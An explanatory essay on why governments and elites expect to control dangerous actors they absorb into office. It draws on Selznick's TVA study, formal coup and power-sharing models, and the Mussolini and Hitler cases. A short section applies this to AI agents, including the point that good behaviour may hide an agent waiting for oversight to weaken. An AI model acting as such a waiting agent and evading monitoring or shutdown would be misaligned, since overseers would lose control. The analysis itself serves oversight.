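# Absorbing dangerous actors into institutions: why elites expect to keep control, and how that fails

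## What absorbing a dangerous actor means, and what it assumes

Absorption means giving a dangerous actor a regular office, rank or legal status inside an institution in order to contain it. The host, meaning the government, ruling elite or other organisation that takes the actor in, expects to supervise it there. For example, a militia becomes a brigade of the national army, or a party that despises parliament gets ministries. Much of the academic literature calls this co-optation. The best-known example is the decision of German conservatives to bring Adolf Hitler into office as chancellor in January 1933, in a cabinet where they held most of the posts.

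The main alternative to absorption is exclusion, which means keeping the actor out of office or service by refusal, ban or force. A president can exclude somebody simply by declining to appoint them. Repression is the violent form of exclusion, and uses arrests and disarmament to try to destroy the actor as well as keep it from office. A host can also pay the actor to stay away, as English kings paid Viking fleets, which gives the actor money but no authority. Or the host can bargain with an actor that remains outside, for example by signing a ceasefire or accepting the votes of a party that holds no ministries. Each side then keeps its own organisation and command.

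Absorption differs from payment and bargaining because the actor may now act in the institution's name. A minister's order is an order of the state, and the police who obey it usually assume it is lawful. The actor also gets things an outsider would have to steal, such as files, budgets and advance notice of the host's plans. In return, the host gains the right to command, inspect and dismiss the actor. The host therefore gives up distance and relies on supervision. Many cases are borderline. For example, a militia that draws army pay but obeys only its old commander is formally absorbed but still behaves mostly like an outside force.

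### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The standard account of how an institution takes in a threat comes from *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the American sociologist Philip Selznick. It studies the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal dam-building agency that Congress created in 1933 to control the Tennessee River, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the South. The agency's leaders professed a "grass roots" doctrine of working through the valley's own institutions. Selznick called much of what happened under this doctrine co-optation. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes his definition, in which an organisation absorbs "new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" to avert "threats to its stability or existence".

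Selznick explains why an agency backed by the federal government would need to do this by distinguishing formal authority from social power. Congress can give an agency the legal right to act, but not the loyalty of local farmers. In the Tennessee Valley, the state agricultural colleges had much of that loyalty through their extension services, the networks of county agents who advised farmers. Selznick argued that an authority cut off from the sources of social power is in danger, either because people lose their attachment to it or because other leaders control those sources. The TVA therefore had to come to terms with the institutions that could, in a phrase Betz quotes, "smooth or block its way", more than with the people at large.

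Selznick described two kinds of co-optation. An organisation uses formal co-optation when it needs legitimacy or administrative access to the public. It gives outsiders seats and titles, and they lend their names and do some of the work, but the same people keep making the decisions. The TVA did this with local voluntary associations, which shared the "burdens of and responsibility for power, rather than power itself", as Selznick put it in a passage quoted in Loyola University Chicago's account of the agency. An organisation uses informal co-optation when it is under pressure from a particular centre of power that could do it real harm. It gives the outsider a real say in policy, often without either side publicising the arrangement.

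The labels are a little unhelpful, since formal co-optation is the weaker kind. They also describe results better than intentions. A host can plan for formal co-optation and end up with the informal kind because a title it thought was empty turns out to carry power.

The TVA gave the agricultural colleges a real say by bringing the region's agriculturists into its policy-making, which, as Betz notes, accommodated a critical centre of power in the valley states. It left most of its farm programme to the colleges and their extension services. Selznick reported that the TVA gained defenders in the region while private power companies were fighting its electricity programme, and that the agriculturists gained a base inside a federal agency. They used that base well beyond farming, opposing public ownership of wide strips of reservoir shore. They also took the colleges' side against rival New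 Deal agencies, including the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to poor farmers and tenants.

The host itself changed, which is the important finding for anyone thinking of absorbing a dangerous actor. Selznick explained this by "commitments", his term for lines of action that circumstances enforce. An agency makes a concession to a partner. Its staff then build routines around the concession, hire people who get on with the partner and make promises that assume the partner's goodwill. Each step is small and has a local reason, but together they narrow the agency's later choices. *Missing in Action* (2015), a chapter on Selznick's place in institutional theory, lists this deflection of goals by interest groups among his main concerns.

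The host's public language can hide the change. Selznick noted that the TVA found it convenient to treat the existing local agencies as if they were the people. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* similarly criticizes David Lilienthal, one of the TVA's three directors, for presenting the agency's self-serving compromises as visionary ideals. The same essay credits the TVA with real success, so the bargain with the colleges may well have been worthwhile.

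One agency is weak evidence for a general law, and later work both supports and complicates Selznick's. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* analysed performance data from 500 organisations over five years and found, as Selznick did, that outside partners can bias an organisation's actions towards its better-off clients. *New Organizational Leadership* compared cases in global financial and environmental governance and found that outcomes varied dramatically, with leadership sometimes passing to the outsiders an organisation had brought in and sometimes staying with the old leaders. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) stresses the opposite danger to the one at the TVA, that leaders invite others to share power while working to keep it for themselves. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the TVA's early years, emphasises New Deal conflicts and "ruthless domination", which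 leaves less for co-optation to explain.

So co-optation can end with either side in control. Selznick showed how a partner can change its host through ordinary administration, but the partner he studied, a college of agriculture, posed no threat of overthrowing the TVA. His study doesn't estimate how often an armed or revolutionary partner would do more harm.

### Why hosts choose absorption

Hosts often have good reasons for running this risk. The most obvious is that the actor has soldiers, voters or skills that the host needs but lacks. A government short of troops wants the militia's fighters, and a cabinet without a majority wants the radical party's seats. But this need also weakens the host afterwards, because a host that depends on the newcomer to govern cannot easily threaten to remove it.

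Repression also takes a lot of resources, and it can fail. It may start the war that the host wanted to avoid, or depend on an army that would refuse the order. Absorption looks easier and safer by comparison. But if suppressing the actor was too difficult or risky while it was outside, the host needs a reason to expect that removing it will be easier once it has an office, a budget and friends in the building. Often nobody gives one, though sometimes one exists. For example, soldiers scattered among mixed units are harder to mobilise than soldiers in their own camp.

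Rivalry among elites can push a host into a deal that it would prefer nobody to make. Suppose two factions can each court the dangerous actor or refuse it, and score the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both refuse, each gets 3. If only one courts the actor, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both court it, the actor plays them off against each other and each gets 2. Each faction does better by courting the actor, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can trap a faction that sees the actor's danger clearly. A binding agreement to refuse would solve the problem, but factions in this position are unlikely to be able to make and keep one.

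The host may also believe that the actor is past its peak and will accept modest terms because its money is running out, its votes are falling or its fighters are going home. But if the actor really is in decline, the host could wait, and excluding it would get easier every month. Giving it an office may stop the decline. The best reply is that declines can reverse, and that the host can get terms it could enforce while the actor is weak. That reply is sound only if the terms would still bind the actor after it recovers.

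### Six assumptions of control

Whatever its motive, a host that absorbs a dangerous actor expects to stay in charge. That expectation usually rests on some mix of six beliefs: outnumbering, dependence, information, moderation, unity and reversal. These beliefs fail in different ways, with different early signs of failure, so it helps to separate them.

Outnumbering is the belief that the host's people hold enough posts or votes to block the newcomer. The majority can do so only if the important decisions pass through the body where it sits and the posts carry roughly equal weight. Nine seats on a committee of ten give the host no protection if the newcomer commands the police and the other nine members hold minor posts. Warning signs are that the newcomer bargains hard for one post and cares little about the rest, or that important decisions have already been made by the time the majority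 meets.

Dependence is the belief that the newcomer needs the host's money, legitimacy or arms more than the host needs the newcomer. This holds only if the newcomer has no other supplier and the host could survive cutting off supplies. In farm policy at the TVA, it was largely the agency that needed the colleges, because it wanted their standing in the valley. A newcomer may also depend on the host at first but no longer do so two years later. The early sign is that it finds its own revenue, recruits its own men or acquires a public following that does not depend on the host. An armed newcomer also presents the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow that ruler.

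A host that relies on information to keep control expects to see what the newcomer is doing in time to act. For this to work, reports must reach the host through channels the newcomer doesn't control, someone must understand them, and the warning must come before the harm. Timing is easy to overlook, but even a perfect quarterly audit can't stop a coup that takes one night. This oversight is already failing when most of what the host knows about the newcomer comes from the newcomer, or when supervisors keep learning of its actions after the fact.

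Moderation is the belief that office, responsibility or a stake in the system will change the newcomer's aims or conduct. Selznick's second book, *The Organizational Weapon* (1952), considers the newcomer's side through a model of the Communist "combat party", a party organised to gain power inside other institutions. In Betz's summary, such a party faced two dangers. If it kept to itself, it had no influence, and if it joined larger bodies, its members might come to put those bodies' interests above the party's. To guard against the second danger, Leninist organisers isolated members from friends and relatives, filled their time and made them report back regularly. Even after a formal merger, the cadre group was to survive inside the larger body, with its own committee, literature and training.

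This model describes how the party was supposed to work, and much of its material is party doctrine, so it doesn't show how often the party succeeded. It does suggest that moderation is a real force, since revolutionaries worked so hard to prevent it. For moderation to hold, the newcomer's members must come to depend on the institution for their careers and give it their loyalty, and their separate organisation must wither. If the newcomer keeps its own chain of command, schooling and discipline, that is an early sign of failure.

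Good behaviour is a much poorer guide. A newcomer that has changed will behave well, but so will one that is waiting until the host can no longer punish it. Suppose a host thinks the two are equally likely, and gives a sincere newcomer a 95% chance of behaving well for a year and a waiting one a 90% chance. After a year of good behaviour, the host should raise its estimate of the chance that the newcomer is sincere only from 50% to about 51%.

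Unity is the belief that the supervisors will act together against the newcomer when they need to. This requires each supervisor to fear the newcomer's victory more than a rival's advantage, and all of them to agree beforehand on what counts as a breach. Both conditions are harder to meet when the hosts absorbed the actor because they were competing for it. The first sign of failure is usually that one supervisor privately seeks separate terms with the newcomer. Another is that the supervisors argue over whether a small breach was a breach at all.

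Reversal is the belief that the newcomer can be dismissed, disarmed or shut down later if the arrangement goes wrong. Besides a legal right of dismissal, this requires somebody willing to give the order and other people willing and able to carry it out. Removing the newcomer must also remain less damaging than putting up with it. Selznick's commitments make removal more damaging through ordinary business, as routines, contracts and careers grow around the new arrangement. Warning signs are a review date that passes without a review, or a newcomer who gains a say over its own removal.

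The six reasons for confidence are far from independent, and a host that counts six may have only one or two separate ones. If each had a 30% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all six would fail together in about 7 cases out of 10,000. The chance can be much higher when they depend on the same conditions. A majority can block a newcomer only if its members vote together, so outnumbering requires unity. Reversal also requires unity, along with information that arrives in time. One event can defeat several safeguards at once. A newcomer that gains control of the police can frighten the majority, stop the reports and make its own dismissal impossible in the same week.

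### Why the question now includes AI

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, then works out and carries out the steps with some independence, using tools to do things like search files, run code or send messages. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers or users do not want. It need not be malicious or conscious, since training can reward something close to what the developers intended but not the same.

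Organisations have begun to give AI agents some of what they give employees, including accounts, permissions and standing duties, and some writers propose giving AI systems a legal status of their own. The people responsible expect to supervise these systems because staff will read the logs (information), the system runs on the company's computers (dependence), and somebody can switch it off (reversal). Moderation is the hardest of the six to apply to AI. A politician may mellow in office, but an AI agent's dispositions come mainly from its training, and giving it a post need not change them.

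## Formal models of loyalty and betrayal

Political scientists have turned some of these beliefs into formal models. Each is a small game with a few players, a fixed order of moves and a number for how much each player values each outcome. The modeller works out what the players would do if each chose as well as possible. The modeller assumes the numbers rather than measuring them, but to choose them has to state exactly why a general would stay loyal. A reader can then ask whether that reason holds in a real case.

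Most formal models of loyalty and betrayal start from the guardianship dilemma, the problem that an army able to protect a ruler can also overthrow her. The usual conclusion is that outside danger makes coups more likely, because frightened rulers build bigger armies. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this reasoning overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies. Mali's army, for example, still faced a Tuareg rebellion after it overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012.

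### The general's choice

In McMahon and Slantchev's game, a ruler picks a general from one of society's groups, chooses how competent he will be, and decides how many military resources, m, to give him. The group matters because some groups benefit more than others from the existing order. The general's benefit from that order is b, on a scale where 0 is death or prison and 1 is the value of ruling. Knowing all this, he either attempts a coup or stays loyal. Whoever then holds power has to fight a threat of size T, which comes from outside the government but can be domestic, such as a rebellion.

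The same formula, called a contest function, settles both fights:

p(m1, m2; θ) = θm1 / (θm1 + m2)

This is the probability that an actor with competence θ and resources m1 beats an opponent with resources m2. If θ is 1, equal forces each win half the time, and a force three times as large wins three times in four. The ruler's guard has a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability p(m,1). The general beats the outside threat with probability p(m,T). Both expressions omit θ for brevity.

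A loyal general enjoys his benefit only if he survives the threat, so loyalty is worth b·p(m,T) to him. A general who attempts a coup gets 1 if he wins both fights and nothing if he loses either, and he pays a cost c whatever happens. The coup is therefore worth p(m,T)·p(m,1) − c. He rebels when this is greater than the value of loyalty, which means when

p(m,T) · [p(m,1) − b] > c

The bracketed expression is how much better off he can expect to be if he attempts a coup than if he stays in his present position, given that the coup may fail. The term in front is the probability that he survives the outside threat and can benefit from that gain.

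Suppose θ = 1, c = 0.1 and m = 3, so that a coup succeeds 75% of the time.

| Threat (T) | General's stake (b) | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.0875 | Stays loyal |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.369 | 0.592 | Rebels |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.600 | 0.592 | Stays loyal |

A general with a stake of 0.40 can gain 0.35 from a coup if he survives the threat. Against the large threat he has only one chance in four of surviving, so his expected gain is less than 0.09. He would lose 0.1 by attempting the coup, so he stays loyal. Against the small threat he will almost certainly survive, so he rebels, and the same force becomes dangerous to the ruler. He switches from loyalty to rebellion when the threat, T, falls below 7.5. McMahon and Slantchev restrict their main analysis to threats of at least 1, but the general also rebels at T = 1, where a coup is worth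 0.4625 to him and loyalty 0.300. Raising his stake to 0.65 cuts the gain to 0.10, which is no more than he loses by trying, so he stays loyal however small the threat is.

This loyalty effect depends on the cost of the coup, c. A larger threat reduces the value of loyalty and the value of a successful coup in the same proportion, because the general must survive to enjoy either. It does not reduce c, so loyalty becomes relatively more attractive. If c were zero, he would compare 0.75 with 0.40 and rebel against any ruler, whatever the threat. However, the model assumes that a successful coup leaves the army as strong as before. A general who expected a coup to split his army would have an extra reason to stay loyal while a serious enemy was nearby.

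### When the ruler misjudges the threat

McMahon and Slantchev find that no coups happen if the ruler knows the size of the threat. A ruler who was certain that a general would rebel would do better to command the same troops herself, so she hires a general only on terms that keep him loyal. She can choose someone from a privileged group, who has a large stake in the existing order. If that isn't enough, she can limit his force to the largest size at which he would stay loyal, and accept worse odds against the enemy. McMahon and Slantchev give the example of Muammar Qaddafi, who had taken power in a coup himself and deliberately kept the Libyan army weak.

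But coups do happen, and they caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. McMahon and Slantchev argue that they happen because the general usually knows more about the threat than the ruler does, since studying threats is his job. Suppose the ruler in the example knows only that the threat is either 1 or 9, and can give her general a force of 3 or 1.3. Her chances of surviving both the general and the enemy are as follows.

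| Force | If the threat is 1 | If the threat is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% (general rebels) | 25% (general loyal) |
| 1.3 | 57% (general loyal) | 13% (general loyal) |

The small force is no danger to the ruler, but it is badly inadequate against a large threat. The large force roughly doubles her chances against a large threat, but it stages a coup if the threat turns out to be small. Leaving aside the cost of the forces, she should choose the large one only if she is at least about 75% sure that the threat is large. Even then the force may overthrow her, so a ruler can lose power without having misjudged the odds. This is why McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the danger comes more from uncertainty about the threat than from the threat itself.

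Asking the general how large the threat is doesn't help much. If the threat is really 1, he gets about 0.23 from serving loyally with the small force and 0.46 from a coup with the large one, so he has reason to exaggerate. A host that learns about the danger of revolution mainly from the militia offering to prevent it has the same problem.

If disagreement about threats causes coups, they should be most common in long periods of peace, when threats are hypothetical, and least common in war, when everyone can see the enemy. McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that fit this pattern. Piplani and Talmadge found that coups are less likely during wars, and Arbatli and Arbatli found the same for international crises. But these findings have other explanations, since soldiers at the front have fewer opportunities to plot and a crisis can rally people around the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge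 that disagreement between rulers and generals is difficult to measure directly, so the pattern is only weak support for their mechanism.

A bigger limitation for studying absorption is that the game ends once somebody has fought the threat. In reality the army is still there afterwards, with the same weapons and a much smaller threat to face. The general who was loyal at T = 9 would rebel as soon as the threat fell below 7.5. McMahon and Slantchev recognise this, and suggest that some rulers may prefer to keep a conflict going for that reason. Hosts often take in a dangerous actor to get through an emergency, and under this model they have no reason to expect loyalty once the emergency is over.

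### Is a less competent agent safer?

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue in *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011) that a ruler may be able to reduce the risk of betrayal by appointing a less competent agent. In their model, the agent, or vizier, has private information about the ruler's enemy. A competent vizier is better at judging the enemy's strength, and therefore when betrayal would benefit him. A ruler who hires a less competent one gets more loyalty for less money. But the ruler would not hire a completely incompetent vizier, who would waste resources because he couldn't tell a weak enemy from a strong one.

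McMahon and Slantchev object that competence in this argument has nothing to do with the ability to win. If an incompetent vizier is also more likely to lose to the enemy, hiring him is much less attractive. In their own model, competence and resources are interchangeable, because only their product, θm, enters the contest function. A general with competence 2 and resources of 1.5 is exactly as useful and dangerous as one with competence 1 and resources of 3. But the ruler has to pay for resources and gets competence free, so she should hire the most competent general available and control the danger through his budget.

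McMahon and Slantchev test this against Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Saddam is often said to have preferred loyal officers to good ones. Many of the loyalists he appointed before the war with Iran performed badly, and he replaced them. If he had accepted competent generals only because of the war, he should have removed them when it ended in 1988. McMahon and Slantchev followed the 27 people other than Saddam who had served in the high command in 1987 or 1988. By 1990 or 1991, 11 held the same position and 8 had been promoted, while the fate of 4 was unknown. This counts against the idea that he immediately returned to appointing incompetent officers. But it's a single case, and the period without threats was short because Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

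The objection to Egorov and Sonin is sound where the ruler controls the budget, but a host that absorbs a militia often doesn't. The militia arrives with its own weapons, men and income, so the host can't reduce m to offset a very capable commander, and his competence becomes a danger in itself. McMahon and Slantchev also treat the general's knowledge of the threat as separate from his competence. If better generals are also better informed, as seems likely, hiring one widens the gap in knowledge that causes the trouble in their model. Egorov and Sonin were right to connect competence with information, though their definition of competence may be odd.

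### Standing aside

The general in McMahon and Slantchev's game can only fight for the ruler or against her. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022), the political scientist Jack Paine adds the option of doing nothing. When crowds fill the capital or rebels approach it, the army can stay in barracks and let the ruler fall. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason, and less because of coups. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, since the new government needs soldiers too. Its officers therefore have little reason to take risks for the old ruler.

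The earlier example shows how much difference this makes, although Paine's model is not built from it. McMahon and Slantchev give the general a payoff of 0 if the outsiders win. At T = 9 he is loyal, but loyalty is worth only 0.100 to him because he will probably lose. If he could instead stand aside and keep a position worth 0.2 under the new government, he would do so. Raising his stake to 0.65 wouldn't stop him, because loyalty would still be worth only about 0.16. The large threat that was supposed to keep him loyal would therefore lead him to abandon the ruler.

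Paine concludes that competent armies stay loyal only against radical movements that threaten the survival of the whole elite. Generals who would keep their posts after a revolution have no reason to fight it. A host therefore has to watch for agents who intend to do nothing when it needs them, as well as for plotters. Supervision designed to detect plots won't reveal such agents.

### Deciding whom to let in

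The ruler in these models has already decided to have a general. Paine (2020) also studies the earlier decision, which is closer to the choice between absorption and exclusion. In *The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma*, a dictator decides whether to share power with a rival elite faction. A faction inside the government can attempt a coup, while one outside can launch a rebellion, which is slower and less likely to succeed.

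*The Dictator's Powersharing Dilemma* (2019), the earlier draft of the article, explains why a faction's strength isn't always a reason to bring it into government. The size and organisation that make a faction dangerous in a rebellion also make it dangerous in government. If somebody is too powerful to leave outside, that is also a reason to fear him inside. Stronger factions belong in government only if strength improves their chances in a rebellion a good deal more than their chances in a coup.

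The draft also adds the mass of the population, who may overthrow the regime whatever the elites do. The dictator can't share power with them and remain a dictator. The important variable is the faction's affinity with the masses, meaning how well it would do if they took over. In simplified notation, a faction inside the government accepts the dictator's offer when

(1 − vn) · (g + x) ≥ s · [1 − n(1 − k)] · (1 − f)

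Here g is the share of the state's revenue that comes with office, x is whatever the dictator adds to it, and s is the chance that a coup succeeds. Fighting destroys a fraction f of the revenue. The masses take over with probability n if the elites are divided, and with the smaller probability vn if they are united. Affinity, k, ranges from 0 to 1, and at 0 the faction loses everything under mass rule.

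If g = 0.3, s = 0.6, f = 0.2 and an excluded faction's rebellion would succeed with probability 0.3, the dictator has to give up more to share power than to exclude the faction, but he faces conflict less often. When he shares power and there is no mass threat, a coup is worth 0.48 to the faction, so he has to add 0.18 to what it already gets from office. Paine assumes that the most he can add is a random amount between nothing and the remaining 0.7, so he faces a coup about 26% of the time. When he excludes the faction, he needs to offer only 0.24 to keep the peace, but he can't offer that much about 34% of the time.

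A serious mass threat, with n = 0.5 and v = 0.2, can either eliminate the risk of a coup or raise it, depending on what the absorbed rival faction expects from the masses. If affinity is 0, the faction is satisfied with about 0.27, which is less than office already provides, so the risk disappears. If affinity is 1, it wants about 0.53, and the dictator faces a coup about 33% of the time.

Paine illustrates the safe case with business elites in Malaysia who feared communism and with white elites in apartheid South Africa. In both countries, he argues, the threat from below held the dictatorship together. In Angola, the opposite case, rival factions had fought for independence without building shared institutions, and the one that won power expected a coup if it let the others in. It excluded them and fought a civil war for decades. Nigeria's first government after independence tolerated officers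 from a rival ethnic minority because they already dominated the officer corps, and a purge could have provoked a countercoup. Paine chose these cases to illustrate the model's conditions, so they show that it can fit quite different outcomes but don't test it.

In Africa since 1945, ethnic groups with positions in central government were 2.2 times as likely as excluded groups to carry out a successful coup. Worldwide, authoritarian regimes that excluded groups making up at least a quarter of the population had armed conflict in 30% of years, compared with 15% for more inclusive regimes. These figures fit the trade-off between coups and rebellions, but they don't isolate the effect of inclusion, because rulers probably exclude the groups they already expect to fight.

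### When entry itself shifts power

A host and a newcomer may both prefer a deal to a fight but fail to make one because of the commitment problem. James Fearon and Robert Powell developed much of the theory for wars between states, where a declining power may attack a rising one because the rising power can't commit to restraint later. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) applies related reasoning to dictators and their opponents, but in this case the deal itself shifts power. An office comes with troops, information or land that the newcomer can use to demand more.

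A simple calculation shows how this blocks a deal. Suppose control of the state is worth 1, and fighting destroys a fifth of that. From outside the government, the newcomer would win a fight 20% of the time, so fighting now is worth 0.64 to the host and 0.16 to the newcomer. A ministry worth 0.25 would leave the host with 0.75, making both sides better off than if they fought. But suppose the ministry includes the police, and raises the newcomer's chance of winning to 60%. Fighting from inside is then worth 0.48 to him. He will want at least that much, whatever he promised, so the host will keep at most 0.52. A host who foresees this prefers to fight now and get 0.64.

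The newcomer may be sincere when he promises to be satisfied with 0.25, but the host can't hold him to it. In this example, the host can safely let him in only if office raises his chance of winning to no more than 45%. This suggests a practical question about any post: how much would it improve the newcomer's chances if he turned on the people who gave it to him?

This problem was especially severe in Chad, where a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, vice-presidency and defence ministry among the three main warring parties and promised to merge their forces. Before the merger, the defence minister attacked the government with his own troops, and he had won by 1982. The problem developed more slowly under medieval kings, who had little hard currency and so rewarded their supporters with land. The families who held this land became a hereditary nobility with their own armies, and for centuries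 the kings of France were weaker than their greatest dukes.

The host could try paying the newcomer to stay outside, but then the host, rather than the newcomer, has the commitment problem. The newcomer knows that the payments may stop once he is less threatening. Older theories of power-sharing focus on this fear and treat an office as a way for the ruler to make a lasting promise. Paine keeps that benefit but also accounts for the power that the newcomer gains from the office. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) likewise treat both as essential, defining power-sharing as a mechanism for dividing the spoils together with a transfer of coercive power.

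The shift in power can also help keep the peace. Rulers can go back on a deal by reshuffling ministers, closing parliament or cancelling elections. A newcomer who can defend his position has less reason to fear this, and so more reason to accept the deal. This is a problem for rulers who rely on being able to undo the deal, because the easier that is, the less the deal is worth to the newcomer and the more reason he has to refuse it or strike first. Paine finds that a transfer of power can be large enough to reassure the newcomer and small enough for the ruler to accept, but there may be no transfer that does both.

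In *Strategic Power Sharing* (2022), Paine finds that letting in a weak challenger can hasten the ruler's overthrow if office raises the challenger to intermediate strength. A ruler who is inclined to appoint a rival because he is weak should therefore consider how strong office will make him.

Some groups do seem able to make credible promises. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, study regimes founded by rebels, which tend to last a long time. Rebel leaders had to delegate to their commanders to win battles, and that shared history makes their later deals credible. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) makes a related argument about professional armies, whose commanders can credibly promise to support a dictator who shares power with the officer corps. These exceptions depend on conditions that most hosts lack when they take in an enemy,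 namely a history of fighting on the same side or an established organisation that backs the commander's promises.

### Control assumptions inside and outside the models

These models cover dependence more fully than the other five control assumptions. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler supplies all the general's resources, and his stake in her regime restores his loyalty in the example. Outnumbering appears only as relative strength in a fight. The models include no committees or votes, so they can't show whether a majority of cabinet posts would protect anyone.

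In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler is uncertain about the enemy but knows her general's competence, his resources and how much he values his position. A host who takes in a militia or a radical party is usually uncertain about all three in the newcomer. The model's ruler also can't dismiss the general or take back his weapons after appointing him, and once he rebels she can rely only on her guard. Paine's 2024 model does let the ruler go back on a deal, so it can show how the newcomer reacts to that possibility.

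McMahon and Slantchev do not model moderation. They assume that every general would like to rule if the terms were good enough, and nothing that happens in the game changes what he wants. A larger stake only gives him more to lose. This works for someone who values a comfortable position, but a committed revolutionary may place almost no value on the salary and title, so his b stays near 0 whatever the host offers. With b at 0, the general in the example rebels even when the threat is 9.

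The models also treat the host as a single person, so they leave out divisions within it. Those divisions can weaken the ruler's defences enough to outweigh whatever else keeps a general loyal. Suppose two factions each control half of the ruler's guard, and one stays at home on the night of the coup. The guard's strength falls from 1 to 0.5, and the general's chance of success rises from 75% to about 86%. Both loyal generals in the first table, the one facing a large threat and the one with a large stake, would now rebel.

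## Conservative governments and fascist leaders: Italy 1921–1925 and Germany 1932–1934

In Italy and Germany between the wars, several politicians shared the decision whether to let a rival in, whereas most of the formal models give that decision to a single ruler. These politicians distrusted one another and courted the same rival. Benito Mussolini and Adolf Hitler each led a party with a private army. Each took office legally, at the invitation of a head of state, in a cabinet where his party held a minority of the posts. Mussolini took a little over two years to free himself from his partners, and Hitler took seventeen months.

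### Italy: Giolitti's bloc and Mussolini's coalition

Giovanni Giolitti, a liberal serving his fifth term as prime minister, had spent his career turning opponents into supporters by giving them favours and places in his majority. He tried this with the Fascists, whose squads were burning Socialist offices and beating or killing union organisers. The Fascists had won no seats in 1919, but in the election of May 1921 Giolitti let them stand on the government's joint list, the National Bloc. He expected them to weaken the Socialists and the Catholic Popular Party and then settle down in parliament.

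The Fascists won about 35 of the 535 seats and went straight into opposition. The Socialists and the Catholics remained the two largest parties, and Giolitti resigned within weeks. In *How Democracies Die* (2018), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt treat Giolitti's alliance with the Fascists as one of several "fateful alliances", in which established politicians lent an extremist their respectability in the hope of using his popularity. After the alliance ended, the Fascists kept the respectability it had given them.

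In October 1922 Fascist squads gathered for a march on Rome. The prime minister, Luigi Facta, asked King Victor Emmanuel III to declare martial law, and the army could probably have dispersed the marchers. The king refused to sign and invited Mussolini to form a government. Capoccia, in *Defence of democracy against the extreme right in inter-war Europe*, counts the king's refusal among the decisions that settled the outcome.

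Mussolini took the interior and foreign ministries himself and gave his party three other posts. Liberals, Catholics, Nationalists and two military chiefs filled most of the rest. The chamber approved this cabinet by 306 votes to 116, although Fascists held only about one seat in fifteen. It then gave the government special powers over taxation and administration for a year. In January 1923 Mussolini turned the Fascist squads, whose threat of force had brought him to office, into a state-paid militia that answered to him.

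Mussolini's partners then helped pass a law that took away their ability to remove him. The Acerbo law of 1923 gave two-thirds of the seats to the list with the most votes, provided it won at least a quarter of the vote. Most of the deputies who let the bill through belonged to parties that stood to lose by it. Giolitti, who chaired the committee that examined the bill, supported it. The Catholics, under pressure from the Vatican, mostly abstained. In the violent election of April 1924, the government list won about 65% of the vote, so the bonus added few seats. The law had more effect before the election, because it led many liberals to conclude that joining Mussolini's list was their only safe route back to parliament.

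The Socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti denounced the election violence and asked the chamber to annul the result. Fascists murdered him on 10 June 1924. Most of the opposition walked out of parliament in protest and waited for the king to act, but he did nothing. On 3 January 1925 Mussolini told the chamber that he took responsibility for everything that had happened and dared the deputies to impeach him, but none tried. The remaining liberal ministers left within days, and the police began closing opposition clubs and newspapers. Giolitti had gone into opposition by then, but his vote made no difference.

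The belief that Mussolini could be dismissed was legally correct, because the king kept that power throughout. But this last safeguard for the coalition depended on the king's willingness to use it, and he did not do so until July 1943, nearly 21 years after Mussolini took office, when Italy was losing the war.

### Schleicher's plan and Papen's plan

German conservatives knew the Italian example, but their parliament could no longer support a government. From 1930, chancellors ruled mainly through emergency decrees that President Paul von Hindenburg signed under Article 48 of the constitution. The Nazis became the largest party in July 1932, with 37% of the vote. Their paramilitary force, the SA, had several times as many men as the army, which the Versailles treaty limited to 100,000.

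General Kurt von Schleicher, who managed the army's political business, planned to bring Nazis into the government as a way of "taming" them. Beck and Jones's *The Nazi Seizure of Power in Historical and Historiographical Perspective* summarises a chapter by Larry Eugene Jones that reconstructs the plan. Schleicher expected responsibility to deprive the Nazis of the advantages of opposition and moderate them, as it had moderated the Social Democrats. They would also bring the popular support that conservatives needed to rewrite the constitution. The army had its own reason to avoid a confrontation, since it hoped to recruit from the SA once it was free to expand. But Schleicher firmly opposed making Hitler chancellor.

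An early version of the bargain had already failed in 1932. Schleicher picked Franz von Papen, a Catholic aristocrat, as chancellor in the middle of that year. According to Papen's memoir, quoted by Alpha History, Schleicher had promised Hitler that the government would lift a ban on the SA and dissolve the Reichstag, the German parliament, and in return the Nazis would tolerate the new cabinet. Papen kept the government's side of the deal. Street fighting then increased, Hitler demanded the chancellorship, and in September his deputies joined the Communists in a vote of no confidence that Papen lost by 512 to 42. The conservatives therefore had direct evidence, months before January 1933, that Hitler would accept concessions and then turn against the government that made them.

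Schleicher became chancellor in December 1932 and tried to work with Gregor Strasser, who ran the Nazi party organisation and had a reputation as a moderate. Strasser resigned his party offices on 8 December, which wrecked the plan. Meissner (1945), in *Otto Meissner, State Secretary in the Office of the Reich President*, testified that Schleicher had hoped to split the party, while Jones argues that he had wanted to strengthen its moderates without provoking a breakaway.

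By mid-January Schleicher had turned to exclusion and asked Hindenburg for emergency powers to dissolve the Reichstag and govern without it. Meissner pointed out that Schleicher had opposed much the same policy when Papen proposed it a few weeks earlier. Hindenburg refused. He doubted the plan was constitutional and had lost confidence in Schleicher, partly because of landowners' complaints about farm policy.

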